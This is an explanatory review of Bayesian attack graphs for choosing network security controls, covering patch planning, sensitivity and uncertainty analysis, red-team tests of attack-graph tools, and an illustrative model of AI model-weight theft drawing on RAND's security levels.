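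Both effects occur in the three-subnet network. Patching the web server lowers the database's compromise probability by 0.03, and patching the browsers lowers it by 0.35. Doing both lowers it by 0.47, more than the sum of the two reductions, because the patches close alternative routes and an attacker blocked on only one can still use the other. Patching MySQL alone also lowers it by 0.47, and the other two patches then add nothing, because every route ends with the MySQL flaw.

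Controls on alternative routes therefore tend to reinforce each other, while controls on the same route overlap. If an attacker has two routes that are both certain to work, closing only one does not reduce expected loss. A method that adds the most useful control at each step would therefore never choose either control, even though the two together would stop the attack.

### Cuts, linear programs and decision networks

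An older approach is to ignore the probabilities and find the cheapest set of changes that closes every route. Suppose that patching MySQL costs 50 because the database has to go offline, while patching Apache costs 10 and patching the browsers costs 15. The cheapest complete cut is then to patch Apache and the browsers, for 25. This method doesn't help an administrator with only 15 to spend, even though patching the browsers alone would reduce the risk by 74%. Even a complete cut closes only the routes that rely on known flaws. Poolsappasit and colleagues report that their trade-off curve includes the minimum-cost solution, so the probabilistic method offers that option along with others.

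*Security Optimization of Dynamic Networks with Probabilistic Graph Modeling and Linear Programming* (Almohri, Watson and colleagues, 2015) uses sequential linear programming to decide where to place security products such as firewalls and intrusion prevention systems. Ordinary linear programming can handle very large problems, but only if the quantity to minimize is a weighted sum of the choices. Compromise probabilities involve products, so the sequential method replaces the true function with a straight-line approximation near the current plan. It solves this simpler problem, moves to the new plan and repeats.

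In the three-subnet network, lowering the Apache exploit's probability by 0.01 lowers the database's probability of compromise by 0.0017. The same reduction lowers it by 0.0038 for the browser exploit and by 0.0078 for the MySQL exploit. Once the browsers are patched, the figure for Apache rises to 0.006, so the approximation has to be recalculated as the plan changes.

Almohri and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges and report that it scales to networks with thousands of components. They tested it on configuration data from a large organization. Their model also covers devices connected only part of the time, and they found that an infected mobile device inside the trusted network gives attackers a preferred route to the target. Convergence doesn't guarantee the best plan, because a method that makes small improvements can stop at a plan that only a large change would improve.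 This is a real danger when controls reinforce each other.

A Bayesian decision network is a Bayesian network with added decision nodes, which the defender sets, and utility nodes, which hold gains and losses. The graph with controls and values is already close to a decision network. The main addition is an arrow from an observation to a decision, which means the defender will see the observation before choosing.

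This lets a defender calculate what a sensor is worth. For example, the earlier sensor, with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, might monitor a machine with a 1% chance of being compromised. An uncleaned compromise costs $100,000, and cleaning costs $5,000 and always works. Without the sensor, the defender does best by doing nothing, and the expected loss is $1,000. With the sensor, the defender cleans the machine only after an alert. Cleaning then costs $288 on average and missed compromises cost another $200, for an expected loss of about $488. The sensor is therefore worth up to about $510.

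### Choosing a response during an attack

During an attack, each response affects what the intruder can do next and what the defender will learn. Suppose that sensor has just raised an alert, so the machine has a 14% chance of being compromised. An intruder on it has a 10% chance each day of causing the $100,000 loss, and a second, independent sensor will report after one day. Over ten days, the expected costs are:

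| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $9,100 |
| Clean the machine at once | $5,000 |
| Wait a day, then clean only if the second sensor raises an alert | $3,700 |

Over a longer period, cleaning is worth its $5,000 cost, and waiting for more information is better still. A defender who considers only the first day would do nothing, because the expected loss for that day is $1,400.

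*Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2015) formulates the defender's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for making a series of decisions without seeing the true state. In each period, the attacker can gain new starting nodes and spread from them by AND and noisy-OR rules. The defender detects each compromised node with some probability and can block services such as SSH or FTP. Blocking a service takes back the nodes that depend on it but disrupts legitimate users, so the cost function includes compromise and disruption.

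The defender's belief *π* gives a probability for each possible combination of compromised nodes. The lowest achievable expected cost from that belief satisfies

*V*(*π*) = min<sub>u</sub> [ *C*(*π*, *u*) + *ρ* Σ<sub>y</sub> Pr(*y* | *π*, *u*) × *V*(*π*′) ]

Here *u* is the set of services to block, *C* the immediate cost, *y* what the defender might observe next, and *π*′ the belief updated with that observation. The discount factor *ρ* gives later costs less weight. Solving the equation gives a policy, which specifies the best response for every belief. Miehling and colleagues define and compute such policies.

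To make this feasible, they allow only states in which the attacker has met the requirements of every compromised node, and they assume that the graph contains only AND nodes. A chain of 20 steps then has 21 possible states instead of 1,048,576. But a graph without OR nodes has no alternative routes, and those routes are a main reason to plan controls together. They also assume no false alarms, so an alert proves a compromise, but a compromise can still occur without an alert.

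*Control-Theoretic Approaches to Cyber-Security* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2019), a later work by the same researchers, compares this approach with planning for the worst case. Minimizing expected loss allows efficient sampling methods but needs probabilities that may be hard to justify. Minimizing the worst possible damage needs fewer assumptions but is much harder to compute. It can also be very cautious. In the example above, a worst-case planner would clean the machine at once, however unlikely a compromise was.

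### When the control can do harm

In a power grid or a railway, a faulty patch can stop the equipment it was meant to protect. Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026), in *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore look for plans that balance a low probability of a successful attack, a low probability of severe impact, and high availability. Each plan gives every vulnerability a mitigation probability, and a higher value makes exploitation less likely. They run a 10,000-trial search 100 times and recommend the controls that most consistently rank highest.

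Huang and colleagues apply the method to solar inverters, the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid and a hypothetical attack on railway signalling. In the Ukrainian case, the best plan sets all eleven mitigation probabilities to at least 0.97, but this lowers the probability of a successful attack only from 0.164 in the initial assessment to 0.149. They attribute the remaining risk of severe impact, 0.29, to dependencies between components. But if all eleven exploits nearly always failed, an attack that relied on them should nearly always fail too, so the model may underestimate how much the controls reduce risk.

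For lack of field data, Huang and colleagues assume that every mitigation has a 0.5 chance of causing a failure. That is surely too high for most patches, and it exaggerates the conflict between security and availability. They also state that applying two of the seven top-ranked controls in the Ukrainian case achieves only two-sevenths of the benefit. This assumes that the controls' benefits are equal and additive, but the pairs in the 13-control experiment show that this assumption is unreliable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independently verified best plan to compare with theirs.

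### What if attackers adapt?

An attacker who finds one route closed will try another, so a plan that is optimal against past attacks may work poorly against later ones. The standard model partly accounts for this because it assumes the attacker tries every route in the graph. The probability of compromise after a patch therefore includes attacks by the remaining routes.

The model doesn't account for attackers putting more effort into the routes that a control leaves open. After the administrator patches the browsers in the three-subnet network, the model gives the database a compromise probability of 0.12. If the attacker responds by working on the Apache exploit until its chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the database's compromise probability becomes 0.30. The patch is still worth installing, but it provides only about half the predicted benefit.

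Jiang and colleagues simulate an attacker who revises their plan after each of the defender's actions, weighing the value of each target against the cost of the exploit and the risk of detection. They compare four fixed rules for choosing patches with an adaptive rule that learns to change its priorities. They ran each rule 100 times with a budget of $7,500. The last column shows the value protected minus the patching cost.

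| Patching rule | Runs without a compromise | Value protected | Patching cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS only | 7% | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 |
| CVSS and EPSS | 6% | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 |
| Business value | 11% | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 |
| Risk reduced per unit of cost | 7% | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 |
| Adaptive | 21% | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 |

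The adaptive rule prevents every compromise about twice as often as the next best rule, but it spends almost the whole budget. Its return after costs is slightly lower than that of the fixed rule that protects the most valuable assets first. The adaptive rule therefore suits a company that mainly wants to avoid any breach, but a company that wants the best return has no clear reason to prefer it. The study doesn't separate its results for attackers who adapt from those for attackers who follow a fixed script, so it doesn't show how much an attacker's ability to adapt hurts the defender.

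### Counting one harm several times

Poolsappasit and colleagues add up expected losses over all the nodes, which can count the same harm more than once. In the three-subnet network, suppose the only harm is the theft of data worth $1 million. A careless analyst might enter that loss at two nodes, one for network access to the database and one for control of it:

| Patch | Expected loss, theft counted once | Theft counted at both nodes |
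|---|---|---|
| None | $466,000 | $1,242,000 |
| Browsers | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| MySQL | $0 | $776,000 |

Without patches, the double-counted loss exceeds the value of the data. More seriously, double counting makes patching MySQL look worse than patching the browsers. Patching MySQL prevents the theft completely, but the attacker can still reach the database server over the network, and double counting includes that access as a loss.

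Adding up losses is correct if each node's loss is a separate harm. This holds even though the compromises depend on each other, because the expected total of several losses is always the sum of their expected values. The analyst should therefore assign losses only to nodes that represent a harm in themselves, such as stolen data or a stopped service. The formula allows a loss of zero for nodes that only help the attacker reach other nodes.

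Huang and colleagues avoid most double counting of losses by scoring risk at a single node, the attacker's final goal. This suits an attack with one clear aim, but it leaves out damage along the way, such as the cost of rebuilding a hundred workstations. If the same data is on two servers, the analyst can add an OR node for "the attacker has copied the data from either server" and enter the loss only there.

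## How far can the results be trusted when the inputs are guesses?

Every compromise probability in a Bayesian attack graph depends on exploit probabilities that somebody guessed or converted from a severity score. An analyst can calculate how much these inputs affect the result by changing one at a time or by replacing single numbers with ranges. Neither method can detect an attack route that is missing from the graph, so someone also has to compare the graph with real attacks.

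### Which guess matters most?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when an input changes. It is simplest in the form of the graph where only the leaves are random. If a leaf is true with probability *p*, the compromise probability of a target *T* is

Pr(*T*) = *p* × Pr(*T* | leaf is true) + (1 − *p*) × Pr(*T* | leaf is false)

The leaves are independent, so neither conditional probability depends on *p*. A plot of Pr(*T*) against *p* is therefore a straight line, and its slope, the derivative, is

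Sensitivity = Pr(*T* | leaf is true) − Pr(*T* | leaf is false)

The four-node example has one leaf for the presence of an attacker and one for each exploit. For root access (node A), the sensitivities are:

| Leaf | Probability | Pr(A) if leaf is true | Pr(A) if leaf is false | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker present | 0.70 | 0.866 | 0 | 0.866 |
| Exploit from D to B works | 0.85 | 0.627 | 0.490 | 0.137 |
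| Exploit from D to C works | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.387 | 0.313 |
| Exploit from B to A works | 0.65 | 0.669 | 0.490 | 0.179 |
| Exploit from C to A works | 1.00 | 0.606 | 0.387 | 0.219 |

If the exploit from D to C really works with probability 0.60 instead of 0.70, Pr(A) falls by 0.1 × 0.313, from 0.606 to 0.575. This calculation is exact for a change of any size if only one input changes. If several change together, adding their separate effects gives only an approximation.

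Whether an estimate needs more work depends on its uncertainty as well as its sensitivity. Suppose the analyst has tested the exploit from D to C and trusts the 0.70 to within 0.05, but knows only that the exploit from B to A works with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. The first estimate could move Pr(A) over a range of 0.1 × 0.313 = 0.03, and the second over a range of 0.7 × 0.179 = 0.12, so the second is the one to improve, even though its sensitivity is lower.

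Sensitivity alone also doesn't rank patches. A patch lowers a leaf's probability from *p* to 0, so its benefit is *p* times the sensitivity. Patching the exploit from D to C or the one from C to A has the same benefit, 0.219, because either patch closes the same route.

### Two simulations for each leaf

An analyst can estimate sensitivities on a large graph by sampling. One method is to draw a leaf's probability at random between 0 and 1, simulate the network many times, and plot the resulting distribution for the target. A wide distribution means that the leaf matters. Matthews and colleagues (2021) instead run two simulations per leaf, one with the leaf set to true and one with it set to false, and subtract the results.

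They demonstrate the method on the three-subnet network, with the database as the target. The last column of this table is an exact calculation using Singhal and Ou's probabilities:

| Leaf | Sampled sensitivity | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| The MySQL exploit works | 0.778 | 0.776 |
| An employee visits a malicious site | 0.439 | 0.432 |
| Workstations can connect to the database | 0.353 | 0.346 |
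| The web server can connect to the database | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Workstations can connect to the web server | 0.008 | 0 |

The MySQL exploit matters most because every route ends with it. The web server's connection to the database hardly matters, since an attacker can usually reach the database from a workstation instead.

The sampled values are all within 0.01 of the exact ones, which is close enough to rank the leaves. But the last leaf should have no effect, because an attacker can already reach the web server from the internet. A small sampled sensitivity can therefore be pure noise. Using the same random draws in both simulations and changing only that leaf would give exactly 0.

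### Varying all the guesses together

To see the combined effect of several uncertain inputs, the analyst can give each one a distribution, draw a value from each, calculate the target's probability and repeat. Suppose an attack takes five steps in a row, and each exploit probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the average result is 0.018, and 90% of the results lie between about 0.008 and 0.034.

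The errors in the five estimates may well be correlated, since one person may have made them all and been too optimistic every time, or one CVSS recipe may have produced them all. If the five probabilities are always equal, the average result rises to 0.026 and the 90% range widens to 0.003–0.069. Treating the estimates as independent can therefore make a result look much more certain than it is.

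### Intervals in place of single numbers

An analyst who can't justify a distribution can give an interval for each input and make no claim about which values inside it are more likely. This is a form of imprecise probability. In the five-step example, the lowest result is 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 0.002 and the highest is 0.6<sup>5</sup> = 0.078, so a twofold range in each input produces a 32-fold range in the result.

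If a graph has only AND and OR nodes, calculating the target's probability once with every input at its lowest value and once with every input at its highest gives the exact bounds, however many inputs are uncertain. Making a leaf true in such a graph can give the attacker new options but never takes one away, so raising an input never lowers the target's probability. Nguyen (2018) proves this in *An Approach to Incorporating Uncertainty in Network Security Analysis* for a general class of graphs, including those with cycles and those where one underlying fact affects several steps.

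The rule can fail if a node has a negative influence, meaning that making it true closes a route. Suppose an attacker has time for only one of two routes, which succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the chance that the attacker picks the first route lowers the chance of success. With such influences, a bound may come from setting some inputs high and others low, and Nguyen shows that finding the bounds is NP-hard in general.

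An analyst can sometimes choose between two plans even when the input intervals are wide. In the three-subnet network, suppose the exploit probability is between 0.1 and 0.4 for Apache, 0.7 and 1 for the browser, and 0.4 and 0.8 for MySQL. Patching the web server leaves the database with a compromise probability between 0.22 and 0.64, and patching the browsers leaves it between 0.04 and 0.32. These ranges overlap, but patching the browsers is better for every combination of inputs. With the browsers patched, an attacker needs the Apache exploit, which has a probability of at most 0.4. Patching the web server still leaves a route through a malicious page and the browser, with a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Both routes also need the MySQL exploit, so its probability doesn't change which plan is better. An analyst should therefore put bounds on the difference between two plans instead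 of comparing their separate ranges.

Much of the work on uncertain inputs concerns attack trees, simpler diagrams that break a single goal into steps joined by AND and OR. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018), Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues observe that data may exist for an intermediate step but not for the basic steps below it, or may be inconsistent. Their method lets the analyst enter known values at any level of the tree, along with extra relations between steps. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) uses fuzzy numbers, which give each possible value a degree of plausibility, and provides an algorithm for propagating them up the tree.

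*QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) starts from statistical estimates, each of which lies within a known distance of the true value with a known level of confidence, and calculates rigorous bounds on the final result. With more inputs, the chance that at least one estimate is further off than stated can grow. If each of five estimates has a 95% chance of being within its stated distance, the chance that all five are could be as low as 75%.

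### Why posterior probabilities need more care

Once evidence is added, setting all inputs low and then high no longer gives the right bounds. A posterior probability is one probability divided by another, and raising an input can increase the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator. In the four-node example, suppose root access has been proven. Raising the success probability of the exploit from B to A makes it more likely that the attacker got in through B, which lowers the posterior probability of C.

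Suppose the exploits from D to B, from D to C and from B to A each have a probability within 0.1 of the original estimate, and the other inputs are exact. The bounds are:

| Quantity | All inputs low | All inputs high | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access, before any evidence | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| C, after proof of root access | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.68 to 0.91 |

The shortcut makes the second range look less than a third as wide as it is. The true extremes come from making the route through C unlikely and the route through B likely, and then the reverse. The extremes always occur with each input at one end of its interval, so an analyst can find them by checking every combination of endpoints. There are eight combinations for three inputs, but more than a billion for thirty.

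A credal network is a Bayesian network that allows imprecise probabilities. According to *Logical Credal Networks* (2021), it replaces single conditional distributions with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Choosing one distribution from each set gives an ordinary Bayesian network. The lowest and highest probabilities of an event across all possible choices are its lower and upper bounds, which can be computed before or after evidence is observed.

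Misuri, Khakzad and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures*, apply a credal network to a physical attack on a chemical storage site. Intruders can arrive by land or water and must get past obstacles such as fences, cameras and a patrol. Each of the eight basic steps has an illustrative probability interval 0.1 wide, such as 0.2 to 0.3 for eluding the patrol. The resulting probability of a successful attack is between 0.0017 and 0.0096, the same values you get by setting every input to its lowest or highest value. After evidence that an attack had succeeded or failed, the intervals for the individual obstacles were generally wider, so learning the outcome can leave an investigator with less precise probabilities for how it happened.

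No comparable published work seems to apply credal networks to the attack graph of a computer network. The mathematics would carry over directly, but the posterior bounds would be hard to compute on a large graph.

### When the graph itself is wrong

None of these methods can correct for a missing route. Suppose the graph omits a one-step alternative to the five-step attack, and that step works with probability 0.1. The true compromise probability is then between 0.10 and 0.17, while the analyst reports a range of 0.002 to 0.078, which doesn't overlap with it. Widening the five intervals slightly wouldn't help, because the error comes from the omitted route.

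A graph can also contain a route that doesn't exist, perhaps because a firewall rule is out of date, or it can show an attacker gaining the wrong privilege after a successful exploit. These errors are easy to overlook because the computed probability looks equally precise whether the graph is right or wrong. Agiollo and colleagues found that systems which use an attack graph to check intrusion alerts generally treat the graph as complete and reliable.

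### What the university servers showed

*An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known study on working machines. It covers seven Windows servers in Kansas State University's computing department, which the researchers scanned daily. It reports the servers' compromise probabilities on three dates between November 2010 and February 2011, assuming an attacker could connect to each server directly.

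Most of the probabilities stayed the same. On two servers, the February scan found a new flaw that could give an ordinary user administrator access. The probability that an attacker gains administrator access rose from 0 to 0.27 on one and from 0 to 0.32 on the other. Zhang and colleagues compared such changes with the scan reports and concluded that the model reflected the real security situation.

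This check is partly circular, because the scan reports were also the model's input. It shows that the calculation responds sensibly to new flaws, but not that an attacker would succeed 32% of the time. The November figures imply that a dedicated attacker would gain at least ordinary access to five or six of the seven servers, which nobody tested.

The researchers grouped flaws by application in response to the administrator's comments, but the administrator still disagreed with the corrected model's results on how urgent the patches were. The only outside check on the model was this one expert's judgement, which only partly supported it. Neither this paper nor the 2013 paper by Homer and colleagues compares the probabilities with actual intrusions.

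Researchers often test a tool by comparing its results with experts' judgements instead of with attacks. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a Swedish study of a probabilistic modelling tool, used a form of Turing test on a model of an industrial control system. Such a test can show that a tool's assessments resemble an expert's, but both may be wrong about what attackers can do.

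### What happened when red teams attacked

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of real attack attempts. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. The targets were 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. Scripts simulated users who opened every link and attachment. Two teams of Swedish security specialists attacked the machines for two days in November 2012, using only publicly available tools and exploits.

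The researchers gave MulVAL the network's configuration and the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner, Nexpose. They then compared its predictions about full administrative control with what the teams achieved:

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines compromised | Machines not compromised | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine when MulVAL had predicted that they couldn't as when it had predicted that they could. The 74 machines in the top row are weak evidence against the tool, because a team's failure to take over a machine in two days doesn't prove that an attack is impossible. The 34 in the bottom row are clear errors, because the attackers took over machines that MulVAL had predicted they couldn't.

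Two faults combined to cause the 34 wrong predictions. The first was that the scanner missed the flaws the teams had used to break into these machines. A single Windows flaw accounted for 24 of the 40 machines taken over. Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only seven of the 34 predictions. The second fault was that MulVAL assumed an exploit from another machine gave the attacker only some user's privileges, when these exploits gave full control. Correcting both faults made MulVAL predict all or nearly all of the successful attacks.

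That correction doesn't make the graph a good predictor. When Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access as enough, MulVAL also predicted that the attackers could get into the vast majority of the machines they never took over. A graph that marks nearly everything as reachable needs probabilities to be useful, and this experiment didn't test any probabilities. The researchers recommend testing methods, including probabilistic ones, that rank the routes.

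If an analyst had turned the experiment's original graph into a Bayesian attack graph by adding exploit probabilities, at least 31 of the 40 compromised machines would have had a zero probability of full control, however accurate the estimates for the known flaws were.

The result may not hold for other networks or tools. The test used one scanner and one attack-graph tool on unusually vulnerable networks, where some machines had gone a decade without updates. Scanners and MulVAL may also have improved since 2012. But Sommestad and Sandström point out that well-known flaws should have made prediction easier, and they expect similar tools to have similar problems.

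### What a calibration test would need

None of these studies tests calibration, which is whether attackers take over about 30% of the machines that the model gives a 30% probability of compromise. Published calibration tests of Bayesian attack graphs against real attacks are hard to find. Ordinary incident records aren't enough for such a test, because the usual model gives the chance of success for an attacker who tries every route, while a server may go a year without a break-in only because nobody tried.

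Red-team exercises solve that problem, but they provide fewer independent observations than the number of machines attacked. In the Swedish exercise, attackers compromised 24 machines through the same flaw, so the results were closer to one observation than to 24. A convincing test would need many separate networks or many independent attacks on each, with the predictions fixed in advance. AI agents could cheaply run repeated attacks on simulated networks like those the UK AI Security Institute uses. The result would apply to those agents on those networks, and an analyst would still have to argue that other attackers behave similarly.

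## What do these models say about theft of AI model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer stores them as files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A thief also avoids most of the cost of creating the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The computing needed to generate about 750 words with such a model costs less than half a cent.

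Weight theft suits an attack graph in several ways. A developer can keep all the copies on a few closely watched servers, so there is essentially one target. RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could reach it, in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Most of these routes end with the same step, moving the weights out of the company's systems. The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Monotonicity also holds at the final node, because a developer can't take back a stolen file.

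Bayesian attack graphs are hard to apply to the theft of model weights because they need a probability for every step of every route an attacker could take, and there are far too few known leaks to estimate these from. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

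The lack of other reported thefts is weak evidence of safety. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If there is a 10% chance that a state has stolen a company's weights, and only one such theft in ten becomes public, then hearing of no theft lowers the probability only to about 9%.

Outsiders also can't draw the attack graph, because developers have good reason to keep their network layouts secret. Even a vulnerability scan would reveal only a few of the 38 kinds of attack.

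### Expert scores for single steps

RAND comes closest to supplying exploit probabilities. It interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, and defined five groups of attackers by their resources. It then scored how likely one operation from each group would be to carry out each attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

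| Attack | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading state institutions, standard operation | Top state institutions, top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking through a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
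| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No attack in RAND's full table becomes less feasible as the attacker's resources grow, partly because each group is defined as having all the capacities of the groups before it. But the experts judged the sizes of the increases, and many are large, which supports giving all the steps a common parent for attacker capability.

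Copying RAND's scores into a probability table and multiplying them along a route would count earlier steps more than once. An exploit probability assumes that the attacker has already met the step's preconditions, but RAND's scores include the chance that the attacker can carry out any prerequisite attacks and is willing to go ahead. The scores also assume that the target has only widely available protections, unless the attack is aimed at a particular defence, and a frontier developer should be better protected than that.

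Each score also describes whichever attacker in the group is best at that attack. The third column may therefore combine a criminal gang's ability to find zero-days with an employee's access, even if no single attacker has both.

Even without these problems, the ranges would be wide. Five independent steps that each score 3 would have a combined probability between 0.01 and 0.08. RAND's experts also disagreed most about state attackers and about attacks outside ordinary digital security, such as physical access, so a developer worried about states would rely most on the least certain numbers. RAND acknowledges that scoring attacks in isolation leaves out an attacker's ability to chain them, which a graph would include.

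### Security levels and the companies' own statements

RAND also defined five security levels, one for each group of attackers. A system at level 3 can "likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders. For this level, RAND's recommendations include giving fewer people access to the weights and limiting that access to software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state institutions, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

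*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses these levels for weights and adds a parallel set for the techniques and know-how behind a model.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. In that report, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But according to Faisal, Anthropic's risk report from August describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It adds that no frontier developer meets that standard.

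Being "just below" level 3 matters especially for theft by insiders, which RAND's benchmark for level 2 doesn't cover. The companies seem to take espionage seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they recruit former intelligence staff.

RAND's security levels are more useful for deciding which attackers a graph should include than for estimating probabilities. If a company is only at level 3, a graph that includes criminals but not states leaves out the attackers most likely to succeed. But RAND doesn't say how often a system at level 3 would stop a crime syndicate, or how often a state would get past it. Two companies at the same level could face quite different risks, and a company could halve its risk without moving up a level.

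### The nearest published models

Published attack graphs for the theft of a frontier model's weights are hard to find, and so are estimates of the overall probability of such a theft. Developers may have made their own graphs, but publishing one would help attackers.

The closest work is on AI-assisted attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks to model nine risks from such attacks. Each network divides an attack into a series of tactics, and the chance that one tactic succeeds depends only on whether the previous one did. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which is used to estimate yearly losses. The paper warns that the networks can't be used for other inferences, such as the chance of success at one tactic given success at another. A developer would need that kind of inference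 to interpret an intrusion alert.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to help decide when AI-enabled attacks have become too dangerous, but gives only an illustrative network for phishing. Its nodes include the AI's command of language and the company's email filters, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper calls for more research on how to build such networks systematically.

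### An illustrative weight store

A small graph can still show which assumptions matter. This example uses invented numbers and describes no real company. An outside attacker can compromise a staff device or a supplier, and may gain privileged access to the company's systems from either. The attacker then needs read access to the weights, and must then get them out undetected.

| Step | Ordinary graph | Highly capable attacker | Any other attacker |
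|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise a staff device | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Compromise an outside supplier | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gain privileged access from the staff device | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gain privileged access from the supplier | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Gain read access to the weights | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Remove the weights undetected | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Result: weights stolen | 0.018 | 0.390 | 0.004 |

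In the ordinary graph, an attacker gains privileged access through a staff device with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and through the supplier with probability 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. The probability that at least one route works is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97 = 0.088. The last two steps reduce this to 0.088 × 0.50 × 0.40, or about 1.8%.

The other two columns add attacker capability as a variable. One attacker in five is highly capable, which keeps each step's average probability the same as in the ordinary graph. The chance of theft is 0.2 × 0.390 + 0.8 × 0.004 = 8.1%, more than four times the chance in the ordinary graph. Highly capable attackers account for 96% of that chance.

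The two versions differ even more once there is evidence. If the company confirms that an attacker has compromised a staff device, the chance of theft rises from 1.8% to 4.5% in the ordinary graph and from 8.1% to 24% in the graph that includes capability. The second increase is larger because the break-in is also evidence that the attacker is highly capable.

The assumption that only one attacker in five is highly capable may be too optimistic for a target that interests governments. If half of attackers were highly capable, the chance of theft would be 20%.

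All these figures are for one determined attacker. If five attackers tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 8.5% in the ordinary graph and 34% with capability included. These estimates are probably too high, because the attackers would face the same defences and tend to fail at the same steps. But 1.8% still understates the total risk for a company that expects several attempts.

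The models can include an insider as a separate route to theft. If that route has a 1% chance of succeeding, the total probability of theft rises from 1.8% to 2.7% in the ordinary graph, and from 8.1% to 9.0% in the graph that includes capability. The insider accounts for over a third of the risk in the first graph and about a tenth in the second.

### Which controls look best?

The next table compares four changes to the weight store. "Ordinary" and "capability" refer to the two versions of the graph, and the last two columns include the insider route.

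| Change | Ordinary | Capability | Ordinary, with insider | Capability, with insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Halve outsiders' chance of undetected removal | 0.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Close the supplier route | 1.2% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Stop all removal by less capable attackers | 0.7% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Close the insider route | not applicable | not applicable | 1.8% | 8.1% |

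Halving the chance of undetected removal is better than closing the supplier route in all four columns, since both outside routes include removal and the supplier is only one way in. An analyst could therefore choose between these two controls without knowing how much capability matters, even though the level of risk differs more than fourfold between the first two columns.

The ranking is less stable for the other two controls. Suppose a monitoring system stops every less capable attacker from removing the weights but never stops a highly capable one. The average chance of undetected removal falls from 0.40 to 0.16, so this control ranks best in the ordinary graph. With capability included, it is the worst of the three outside controls, because it hardly affects the attackers who cause most of the risk. Closing the insider route looks slightly better than halving undetected removal in the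 ordinary graph, but much worse once capability is included.

The ranking of the first two controls stays the same because halving the chance of removal affects both types of attacker in the same proportion. For an analyst comparing controls, knowing whom each one stops therefore matters more here than a precise value for any single step. The comparison leaves out costs, which a company would need before choosing, and the possibility that better monitoring might also catch insiders. If monitoring halved the insiders' chance as well, the totals in the second row would fall to 1.4% and 4.5%.

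The final step succeeds if the attacker finishes copying out the weights before anyone intervenes. This differs from going undetected, because an alarm that goes off after the last file has left doesn't prevent the theft. A slower transfer gives the defender more time to intervene, which is why the size of the weights helps the defender and why RAND's benchmark for level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store.

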